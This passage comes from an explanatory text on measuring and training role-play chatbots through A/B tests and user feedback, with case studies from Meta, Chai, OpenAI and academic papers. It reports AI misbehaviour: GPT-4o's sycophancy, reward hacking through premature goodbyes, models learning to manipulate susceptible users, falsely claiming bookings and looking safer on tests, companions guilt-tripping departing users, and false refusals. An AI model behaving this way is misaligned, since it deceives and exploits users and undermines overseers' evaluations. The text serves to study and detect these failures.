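Here δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. For a win rate of 52%, δ is 0.02, so n is 7.84/0.0016, or about 4,900. Halving the difference quadruples the number:

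| True win rate | Decisive judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 200 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

If 30% of comparisons are ties, getting 4,900 decisive judgements takes 7,000 comparisons. Smith and colleagues' raters needed about a minute and a half per choice, including the chatting, so the comparisons would take roughly 170 hours.

Differences between successive versions are often this small. Before the public launch, Meta's raters preferred each of six new versions to the one before it, but only in 50.2–52.5% of comparisons. Confirming a true win rate of 50.2% would take about 490,000 judgements. The six results are more convincing together, because if successive versions had been equally good, the chance of all six scoring above 50% would have been about 1 in 64. However, Meta chose its versions from several candidates, and picking the best-scoring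 candidate tends to exaggerate the improvement.

Lee suggests starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the difference. But a pilot of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a result of 56% is compatible with a true value anywhere from 42% to 70%. It is safer to choose the smallest worthwhile improvement and calculate the sample size from that. Lee stresses that an inconclusive result doesn't show that two versions are equally good, because the test may have been too small.

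### Why judgements from one conversation aren't independent

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but six judgements from one conversation on the ferry aren't, because they share a rater, a card and a history. Someone who likes taciturn characters may well prefer the new Berit all six times, in which case the last five choices add little to the first.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites the standard correction from survey research, called the design effect:

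design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here, m is the number of judgements per conversation, and ρ measures how alike those judgements are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With six judgements per conversation and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, so the developer would need twice as many judgements, about 9,800 from some 1,630 conversations.

Lee found almost no such effect in Chatbot Arena, but nearly every judgement on a given pair of models there came from a different prompt. Miller's data came from a reading test with many questions per passage, and ignoring which questions shared a passage made the margin of error three times too small. A test in which raters judge every reply in a conversation is closer to the reading test.

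To get a realistic margin of error, *evalci* repeatedly draws random samples of whole groups, which here would be conversations, and measures how much the result varies. This works poorly with few groups, and *GYROval* gives the usual minimum as about 50. Conversations with the same rater are also not independent, so Smith and colleagues allowed each person only one conversation for each combination of model pair and question.

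### Running an A/B test

People in a side-by-side test are asked to notice differences, but a real user sees only one version of Berit and either writes back or doesn't. Meta's A/B tests typically gave each version 10% of the traffic and lasted seven days.

The first check is whether the groups have the expected sizes. Suppose the app assigns users evenly, but the logs contain 10,000 users of the old version and 9,400 of the new one. A gap this large would almost never occur by chance. The new version may be crashing before the app records a first message, in which case the logs omit the users who had the worst experience. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists faulty assignment and lost data among the causes of such mismatches, which can invalidate the test.

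Meta reports two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user is active. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. Lift is the percentage difference between the new version and the old one on either measure:

breadth = sum over all users of (active periods / all periods) / number of users

depth = total use / number of active users

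lift = 100 × (new version's value / old version's value − 1)

To calculate the margin of error, Meta first totals or averages each user's activity, so someone who sends 500 messages counts as one observation, not 500.

### When depth falls although nobody uses the app less

Depth, the average number of messages per active user, can be misleading. Suppose a company assigns 1,000 users to each version for a week. With the old version, 300 people send 3,000 messages, an average of 10. With the new version, 300 similar people also send 3,000 messages, but the new version attracts 60 casual users as well, who send 2 messages each. Its 360 active users send 3,120 messages in total, so the average falls to 8.7 even though nobody uses it less.

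To calculate breadth as well, suppose the 300 regular users are active on three days each and the casual users on one:

| Measure | Old version | New version | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 900 / 7,000 = 12.9% | 960 / 7,000 = 13.7% | +6.7% |
| Depth | 3,000 / 300 = 10 | 3,120 / 360 = 8.7 | −13.3% |
| Messages per assigned user | 3,000 / 1,000 = 3.00 | 3,120 / 1,000 = 3.12 | +4.0% |

Random assignment made the two groups of 1,000 comparable, but depth is measured only for the people who became active. The version influenced who became active, so comparing depth no longer compares random groups.

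Conversely, *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) warns that a bad change can raise the average by driving away light users. If the two versions in the table swapped places, the new one would lose 60 users and 120 messages, but its depth would rise by 15.4%, so a developer who looked only at depth would release it.

Messages per assigned user avoids this problem because it counts inactive people as zero. It equals the share of users who were active multiplied by depth (0.36 × 8.67 = 3.12), so it can't show whether a gain comes from more people or from heavier use by a few. Meta reports both breadth and depth for each version, and its largest gains were 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. The developer can also count the people in each group who sent at least ten messages to see whether heavy use declined.

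### Novelty and short tests

People often use a feature more when it is new. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta et al., 2021) calls this the novelty effect. It uses "primacy effect" for the opposite pattern, in which use grows as people get used to a change. In one example, Microsoft's news page replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the difference shrank rapidly from day to day, and Microsoft stopped the test early. The researchers believe that users were confused and kept clicking in the hope of reaching their email.

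A new Berit could produce a similar rise if users keep regenerating her replies to get the old one back. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a study of chatbots, therefore models the decline in engagement over time with the curve α × t^γ, where α is the starting level, t is time and γ determines how fast engagement falls. Suppose a new version starts 20% ahead of the old one but has a γ 0.1 lower. Its engagement relative to the old version is then 1.2 × t^(−0.1), with t in days. It stays ahead for six days and is about 15% behind by day 30. A seven-day test would show an average lead of about 6%, so the company would release the new version even though its engagement is lower in the long run.

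People who have used the new version for many days are likely to be the most loyal users, so checking whether the effect fades among them isn't enough. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a cleaner design, in which a third group switches from the old version to the new one halfway through. In the second half, this group and the group that started with the new version differ only in how long they have had it. If the group that switched later uses the app more, the novelty is wearing off for the other group.

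A seven-day test can also be too lenient. *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations* (2024) compared pairs of role-playing models for at least seven days, with at least 140 new users per model each day. It counted a difference as real if one model retained more of its users than the other on at least six of the seven days. If two models were equally good and each day's result were a coin toss, one would still lead on at least six days 12.5% of the time. Some of the study's 53 pairs may therefore not have differed at all.

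Short tests also overrepresent heavy users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) points out that the usual estimate includes only people who appear during the experiment. A one-week test will include someone who visits Berit every evening but will probably miss someone who visits once a month.

### Users who are attached to the old version

MiniMax found another reason to distrust A/B tests of role-play. Long-term users have strong habits with a character, and when the company replaced the model, even with a better one, they often felt that the sudden change of style violated the character's established voice. Someone who has talked for months with a Berit who chats freely about Nils won't like it when she answers "Bench is wet", even if the card supports that answer.

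For established users, the test measures the quality of the new version and the disruption of switching together. Testing on new users removes the effect of switching. *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations* did this, as did *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), which used groups of 10,000 new users of the chatbot app Chai. But a version that does better with new users could still drive away the people who use the app most, so it makes sense to analyse new and established users separately.

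If established users write less in the first week, they may be getting used to the new voice or they may be leaving, and only a longer test can distinguish the two. A company that can afford to run both models could also keep existing conversations on the old version and use the new one only for conversations started after the change.

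## Training on users' reactions

Developers can use people's behaviour to choose between two finished models in an A/B test, and also to train the next model. Reactions cost the company almost nothing to collect and come from the app's users rather than paid annotators. But people react to a reply for many reasons, and the training procedure can't distinguish between these reasons.

### What a reaction may mean

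These are the most common user signals, with invented examples from the ferry:

| User signal | What it may show | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or high star rating | The user liked the reply. | Berit agreed with something foolish. |
| Emoji reaction | The reply moved the user. | The user is leaving and wants to end on a friendly note. |
| Regenerated reply | The reply was bad. | Berit's confession was good, and the user wants to see if another version is even better. |
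| Further message | The user wants to go on. | The user is pointing out that they did not get up from the bench. |
| Long session | The story is absorbing. | The user meant to go to bed an hour ago. |
| Written comment | The user explains what was wrong. | Only unusually annoyed or devoted users bother to write. |

The clearest signals are rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users give a Love reaction, shown as a heart, to only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's AI assistant. A reply without a heart may still have been excellent. The chatbot app Chai asks users to rate 5% of replies. Irvine and colleagues found that 84.3% of these ratings were the maximum four stars, so most of the information is in the few low ratings.

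Regeneration is more common but ambiguous. MiniMax found that users of its role-play apps regenerate mostly at turning points, such as a confession, where they try several versions to get the perfect moment. MiniMax also considers session length a good predictor of satisfaction and the number of turns a weaker one. But long sessions aren't always a good sign. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) lists "escapist roleplays" as one of three types of chatbot addiction.

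Written comments are the only signal that includes the reason for a user's reaction, but developers have to convert them into a form a model can learn from. Han and colleagues cite BlenderBot 3x, an earlier chatbot whose developers used users' optional written criticism to correct bad replies. Signals can also have biases specific to one product, as Nie and colleagues found with Meta's AI characters.

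### From a reaction to a training signal

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The app stores each reply with the conversation before it and whatever the user did next.
2. A rule turns the user's action into a label. At Chai, for example, one rule labels a reply "engaging" if the user sent at least two more messages after it.
3. The developer trains a reward model to predict the label from the conversation and the reply.
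4. The reward model then either picks the best of several candidate replies while the user waits, or guides reinforcement learning.
5. The company releases the result, and users' reactions to it supply the data for the next round.

How the reward model learns depends on the kind of label. Suppose a user regenerates Berit's first reply and carries on from the second. The two replies form a preference pair, and the usual training method is based on the Bradley–Terry model, the same model that can rank chatbots from votes. Training tries to make the following number, called the loss, as small as possible:

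loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r is the score that the reward model gives a reply, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the chosen reply scores 1 point more than the rejected one, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, using the natural logarithm. The loss rises to 0.69 if the scores are equal and to 1.31 if the rejected reply scores 1 point more. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected reply's.

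Most signals, such as hearts, apply to a single reply rather than a pair, and nobody knows how the user would have reacted to a different reply. The developer can then train a yes/no classifier, which estimates the probability p that a reply will get a heart. The loss is −log p if the reply got one and −log(1 − p) if it didn't. With p = 0.1, the loss is 2.30 for a reply with a heart and 0.11 for one without.

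A classifier can reduce its loss by learning which scenes attract hearts, whatever the character says in them. Pairs avoid this problem because both replies follow the same conversation with the same user, so a generous user or a touching scene can't explain why one reply won.

Han and colleagues tested how much this reduces accuracy. They took a public set of preference pairs, kept one randomly chosen reply from each pair, and trained a classifier on whether annotators had preferred it. The classifier was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This is encouraging, but the annotators had judged the replies themselves, so the test doesn't show what happens when the label mostly reflects the user's mood.

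### LIGHT, a game that learned from its players

Developers were using players' behaviour to improve role-play before today's language models existed. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) describes LIGHT, a free text-based game set in a medieval fantasy world. The player and a model each play a character and send the other six messages. Another model awards the player stars for good acting. After the conversation, the player can move to a new place, wait for a new character, start again with different roles, or stop.

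Shuster and colleagues trained their models on the lines players wrote, using each as an example of what to say next. They assumed that an engaged player would write good lines even if the model's were poor. They used players' reactions, measured by the share who went on to another round, to compare models rather than to train them. For safety, the models chose their replies from a prepared list, so the team could check every line for offensive language.

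The first models were trained on about 111,000 lines written by paid workers. The second round added 50,982 examples from players, and the third added another 180,010. In a test where the model had to pick a player's actual next line from 20 options, accuracy rose from 81.6% in the first round to 84.6% in the second and 87.6% in the third. By the third round, 13,188 people had played. The only cost of collecting players' lines was advertising, so each line cost about a fifth as much as one from a paid worker.

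Players' behaviour changed less. Between 68% and 75% went on to another round, depending on the model, and training on players' lines raised this share by only 1.3 percentage points (±0.7). The menu of choices at the end of a round had raised it by 3.3 points with the same model, so the share reflects the whole product, not just the character.

The larger of two models also kept fewer players, by 3.2 points. Paid workers who checked both models' replies found that the larger one mixed up identities or places less often (5.3% of replies, compared with 9.1%) but was repetitive or boring more often (5.3%, compared with 2.1%). Choosing the more accurate model would therefore have meant keeping fewer players.

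### Chai's engagement training

In 2023, Irvine and colleagues trained reward models directly on users' reactions. Their chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model, now long outdated, that had been fine-tuned on novels. It wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a much smaller reward model picked the one the user saw.

They compared reward models that predicted different things. Each version went to a separate group of new users for 30 days, and the figures show the change relative to having no reward model:

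| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Regeneration rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most retained the fewest additional users. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real. Perhaps some replies draw another message because they are provocative or confusing, which doesn't make people want to return. A developer who measured only conversation length would have chosen the wrong label, even if the goal was engagement.

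Star ratings helped less. A reward model that predicted whether users would give at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted whether they would give all four lengthened them by 1.2%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones, which fits MiniMax's decision to test for errors.

Conversation length also depended on reply speed, which has nothing to do with the text. Conversations became 3% shorter when the team deliberately delayed replies by one second, and 6% shorter with a two-second delay. If one version of Berit runs on slower servers, its conversations will be shorter, and its users will seem to like her less.

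### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta's study is the most detailed public account of training a large assistant on a single reaction. The team first looked for a signal that correlated with long-term use. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

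This is a correlation, and people who already like a product may both give more hearts and come back more often. Only 0.1% of messages get hearts, so a difference of 10 points is very large, and the figure is weak evidence of what a small increase would do.

Meta trained the heart classifier on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. It increased the proportion of replies with hearts to 10% so that the classifier would have enough of them to learn from. The classifier scored a reply with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts in live tests. But Meta hadn't trained those ten versions to get hearts, so the correlation may not hold for models trained to maximise the score.

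Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three learned from a reward model for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). The heart classifier had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test:

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
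| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The number of hearts per million replies rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 with one version and 1,280 with another. The 28% gain is convincing. The 9.7% gain is less certain because its confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though Meta assigned users, rather than individual prompts, to the versions. If prompts from the same user are similar enough to give a design effect of just 1.2, the smaller gain is no longer statistically significant.

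Among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play and conversations with characters, followed by relationship support and casual companionship. Users had also given the most hearts in these kinds of conversation before. The study didn't measure whether the characters stayed in character, and there is reason to doubt that they did, because the most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, which wouldn't suit some characters.

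One strange side effect was that the model began to say goodbye too early. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. When one user greeted the trained model, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) only in the version with the higher weight, which sometimes said goodbye in message after message. But the use of "bye" nearly tripled in the other version too. Both trained versions also asked only about half as many follow-up questions.

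A label based on whether users sent further messages would have penalised these goodbyes, and training on it can favour replies that make it hard to leave. Training on hearts, another proxy for satisfaction, had the opposite effect and shortened conversations that should have continued.

The classifier also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely give hearts. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the safety reward to compensate. To stop the goodbyes, the team suggests rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores, which lets a charming reply make up for being unhelpful. A role-play app could similarly count a heart only if the reply contains no serious errors and is faithful to the card.

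### How MiniMax filters its signals

MiniMax trains its role-playing models on several signals, including how users regenerate replies and how long their sessions last. It filters these signals before training, and it sorts users into groups and corrects for each group's habits. For example, a regeneration is less informative when it comes from someone who regenerates every reply than from someone who almost never does.

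The company also tries to separate signals that reflect satisfaction from those that only correlate with it. This led it to trust session length more than the number of turns. It then discards signals that fall below a minimum standard of quality. If that standard covers the errors in the company's own test, a thumbs-up would no longer train the model to repeat those errors, such as making the passenger cry.

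During the reinforcement learning that follows, MiniMax monitors the variety of the model's replies and stops training when the variety drops. It found that models often overfit by the second pass through the training data. In role-play, if users react well to blushing, a model trained for too long may make every character blush.

These precautions are sensible, but MiniMax gives no figures on how much each one helps. Its M2-her model also scored poorly for varied language in PALATE, so stopping early may not have preserved as much variety as the company hoped. Filtering can remove accidental clicks and careless users, but it can't remove sessions that are long because the character made it hard to leave, so the meaning of session length remains unclear.

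### Flattery: the withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of training on users' reactions happened in a general assistant. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

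Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' feedback probably made sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Like Meta's experiment, the episode shows that adding one reward reduces the influence of the others. It doesn't show that thumbs data alone caused the problem, because the update made several changes at once.

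OpenAI's tests had missed the sycophancy. Automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the results it had. The users' approval is weak reassurance, because they had the same taste for agreement that had shaped the training.

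An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. But Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users return, are difficult to predict from individual replies. For example, someone may stop visiting Berit after two months because of a new job.

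Flattery can be harder to notice in role-play, because the user may have asked for a character who admires them. It is easier to notice in characters who aren't meant to be admirers. If an enemy general, a bored shopkeeper and Berit all become fascinated by the user within ten messages, the training has probably rewarded admiration.

### Manipulating the few users who reward it

Users' feedback can teach a model worse things than flattery, and only towards some users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users. The training method learns from single labelled replies, so it needs no pairs. The experiments covered four situations:

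- A user talks about a temptation, such as drugs or violence, in a therapy-like chat. The model learned to encourage it.
- A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking.
- A user is undecided about something harmful, such as starting to smoke. The model learned to leave out the disadvantages.
- A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

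These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. In the first experiment, all simulated users rewarded them. In a second experiment on the therapy-like chats, only some did, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It gave opposite answers to two users whose descriptions differed almost only in their character traits.

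The reward favours treating the two groups differently, because a model that encourages everyone loses the approval of the 98% and one that gives everyone good advice loses the approval of the 2%. On companion apps, a model has plenty of information for telling users apart, since people write descriptions of themselves and confide in characters for months.

The obvious remedies helped only in part. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect on the therapy-like chats, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking scenario the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity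 often showed no change after training, and none at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward harmful behaviour, and they acknowledge that this feedback isn't realistic in every situation. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn if such users exist, but not how many do or how often companies' models have learned the same behaviour. Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also behaved this way, so the problem isn't limited to one small model. The newest models may resist it better or target people more skilfully, but these results don't show which.

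### Holding on to users who say goodbye

A user's goodbye is a good place to look for harmful engagement, because the user's wish is clear. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a model playing the user exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye. Two people checked whether the character's reply tried to keep the user from leaving with guilt, a teasing promise, pressure or force, or by ignoring the goodbye.

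Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the answers did. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, had none, so a companion can evidently work without them.

To find out whether such answers work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered either neutrally or with one of five tactics from the apps. Another 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app:

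| The companion's answer to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| It wants to "say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| It grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| It says that it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 70.0 |

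Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a repeat of the experiment, the teasing answer made people more curious, but they expected to enjoy a longer chat only about as much as people who got a neutral farewell. In a sample of the conversations that continued after one of the five tactics, 75.4% of people said again that they wanted to leave, and many kept replying out of politeness. A training rule that rewards further messages would count all of these replies as successes. The teasing answer is the greatest risk because it drew the most messages without making people more inclined to quit, so the company wouldn't notice the problem from engagement figures or complaints.

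De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps behaved this way because of training, instructions from the developers or something else. The pattern is hard to explain by engagement training alone, because Chai, which published its method for such training, had the lowest rate of the five. The researchers also picked popular characters at random for three of the apps, including the two with the highest rates. Some of these characters may have been designed to be possessive, in which case grabbing the user's arm was consistent with the character's description.

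*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) looks at longer-term use through interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them into talking longer and claimed to need their care. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited participants online, partly among people who had posted about their experiences, so the study can't show how common such cases are.

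*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined how GPT-4.1, Character.ai and Replika respond to vulnerable users and found that none of them kept engagement steady when users needed it most. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions. A developer who responds to the evidence on manipulation by making a character withdraw from anyone in distress could therefore leave users without engagement when they most need it.

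### What developers can do about it

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B test results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. The first promise matters most, because OpenAI released the update even though some of its testers had sensed the problem.

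Tests also have to look for the specific behaviors that the training signal might reward. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) provides a rubric that an LLM judge can use to flag "engagement hooks", such as cliffhangers, attempts to make users feel guilty for being away, and unfinished business that gives them a reason to return. The rubric makes an exception for users who have asked for a companion. Role-play needs a further distinction, because cliffhangers are a normal part of stories. Berit's "Stay aboard when we land, and I'll tell you the rest?" is harmless when it invites the passenger to continue a scene, but it is a way of keeping the user in the conversation when they have just written that they need to sleep.

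A simple test is to have the user say goodbye in several hundred conversations with both the old and new versions of the model, and count how often the character resists. Some goodbyes should come from the passenger within the story and others from the user outside it, since a possessive character may reasonably object to the passenger leaving but not to the user ending the conversation. To test for flattery, developers can have users with opposite opinions ask the same character the same question.

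A model that behaves badly towards only 2% of users could still get good average results. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious replies from the conversations used in training, because a general test may not include the cues the model responds to. For a companion app, that means having a person separately read the highest-scoring replies to users who seem lonely, dependent or in crisis, since the filtering model in the booking experiment missed the subtler tricks.

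## Fifteen model versions at Meta

The game LIGHT went through three rounds of learning from its players. Meta repeated a similar cycle to produce fifteen versions of the model behind its AI characters between March 2024 and March 2025. Nie and colleagues published the results, including those of one round that went wrong. Their account is the most detailed public record of what repeated training does to character chatbots.

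The product is AI Studio, where users gave a character a name, a personality and a tone and could share it on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. When Meta (2024) launched AI Studio in the United States in July 2024, the featured characters included a chef's guide to dining customs abroad and a stress ball that helps people through a bad day at work. These are closer to themed assistants than to Berit, although people also used the product for romantic role-play. The first seven model versions came before the launch and the other eight after it.

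All fifteen versions are now old. In August 2026, Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters, and it is moving the existing characters to newer models. The record is still useful because any company that trains repeatedly on its users' conversations can run into the same problems.

### From one version to the next

Suppose Berit were one of these characters and a user had just asked her about Nils. The conversation could affect the next version of the model like this:

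1. Meta samples recent conversations from the public and from the contractors and specialists who test each version (the "internal" traffic). It filters them for privacy and safety and drops near-duplicates. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample, however popular she is, and at least 10% of the samples come from the start of a conversation.
2. Annotators read Berit's description and the conversation, then choose the more engaging of two replies. They also mark false refusals and stock phrases and rewrite poor replies. In a separate task, annotators chat with Berit themselves and mildly provoke her to see whether she keeps to her description.
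3. Meta trains two reward models on these choices. One gives a score to a single reply, while the other reads two replies together and picks the better one. Meta discards pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward models don't learn to judge by these.
4. A model writes several new replies to each sampled message. If the best one scores above a threshold, it becomes a training example. Some of the models that write these replies have 405 billion parameters, while the one users talk to has 70 billion, so it can learn from replies that would cost too much to generate for everyone.
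5. Meta fine-tunes Llama 3.1 on these examples, mixed with others on safety, image generation and general tasks. It then trains the model on a small set of preference pairs, mainly to correct urgent faults in safety and style.
6. Reinforcement learning follows. The reward model for single replies scores several replies to the same message, and training favours those that beat the others.
7. Meta tests the candidates, runs an A/B test and releases the winner. Users' conversations with it supply the next sample.

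Some of these steps had their own A/B tests, in which the age of the conversations used in step 6 mattered most. A model trained on conversations with the latest version had 10.6% higher depth (use per active user) and 1.6% higher breadth (how regularly people were active) than one trained on conversations with earlier versions. Older conversations probably contain situations that no longer arise with the way the newer model talks.

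Meta also had to decide which conversations to train the model on. Picking those where its replies scored badly brought in about four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because the reward model gave lower scores in longer conversations. Meta found it more reliable to pick messages where the scores of the model's replies varied widely, because the model could write a good reply to these but often didn't.

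The cycle improves one reply at a time, and the annotators mainly judge which reply is more engaging. Many would probably pick Berit's confession about Nils. Only the annotators who check whether characters match their descriptions have a clear reason to choose "Bench is wet", so whether Berit stays reserved depends on how much weight the training gives to their labels.

### Small steps before the launch

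Before the launch, Meta relied mainly on people who compared replies side by side. Version 3 won 37.4% of comparisons with GPT-4o and version 7 won 46.2%, so raters still slightly preferred GPT-4o to version 7. Each version's narrow win over the one before it (50.2–52.5%) isn't convincing on its own.

These small gains agree well with the comparisons with GPT-4o, so the model probably did improve, though modestly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of each version beating the previous one can be multiplied. The five steps from version 2 to version 7 give 1.02 × 1.01 × 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.11, or about 1.3, which means that version 7 should beat version 2 about 56% of the time. Against GPT-4o, version 2 won 38.5% of its comparisons and version 7 won 46.2%, which implies that version 7 would beat version 2 about 58% of the time.

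The reward model greatly overestimated this progress. It estimated win rates of 56.2–57.6% for the same five steps, which compound to a win rate of about 80% for version 7 over version 2. The reward model and the human raters may have judged different conversations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a developer without human raters would have thought the model was improving much faster than it was.

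### Eight live tests

After the launch, Meta tested each new version on users for a week. The table shows the change in engagement and how often the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old one's:

| Version | Breadth, % | Depth, % | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4 (±1.3) | +3.5 (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
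| 9 (September) | +1.7 (±1.0) | +1.4 (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1 (±1.2) | +3.8 (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5 (±1.0) | +18.2 (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November) | +0.05 (±0.45) | −2.9 (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1 (±0.6) | +19.4 (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8 (±2.4) | +11.2 (±4.0) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4 (±0.5) | +5.0 (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

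Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as successes. By their own figures, both measures rose in six of them, and both rises exceeded the margin of error in four (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14), which is still a good record. A rise in depth alone could be misleading, but both measures rose clearly in versions 11, 13 and 14, so people almost certainly used the characters more during those weeks.

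Pictures contributed to the gains, as did better conversation. Version 9 let users ask characters for pictures, and Nie and colleagues credit this feature with that version's entire 1.7% rise in breadth. In version 10, the model began to add pictures without being asked whenever it judged that one would enrich the conversation. Nie and colleagues call this the main cause of that version's 2.1% gain, alongside other improvements. A company that offers only text shouldn't expect these gains from training alone.

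If every gain had lasted and each test had compared a version with the one before it, the eight results would compound to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. A one-week test can't show whether the gains lasted. Engagement with AI Studio grew strongly over the period, but Nie and colleagues write that this growth was "not entirely attributable to model updates". New characters or more promotion could also have contributed. Keeping a small group of users on version 7 until the end would have shown how much the later versions contributed, but the paper reports no such group.

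### Keeping to the description

Characters also got better at following their descriptions. Staff and outside specialists chatted with them and mildly provoked them, much as the passenger does with Berit. An LLM judge counted the replies that broke the description, for example by refusing a permitted topic or taking the wrong tone. The share of such replies fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of conversations, it fell from about 27% to 16% over the whole series.

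The 5.8% comes from the first version after the launch, and the paper gives no later figures for that test, so that figure doesn't describe the versions with the largest gains in engagement. The 16% is a better guide to those versions, and would mean that about one reply in six broke the description. Nie and colleagues also don't report how often the judge agreed with people, although their annotators marked the same kind of fault and could have provided the comparison.

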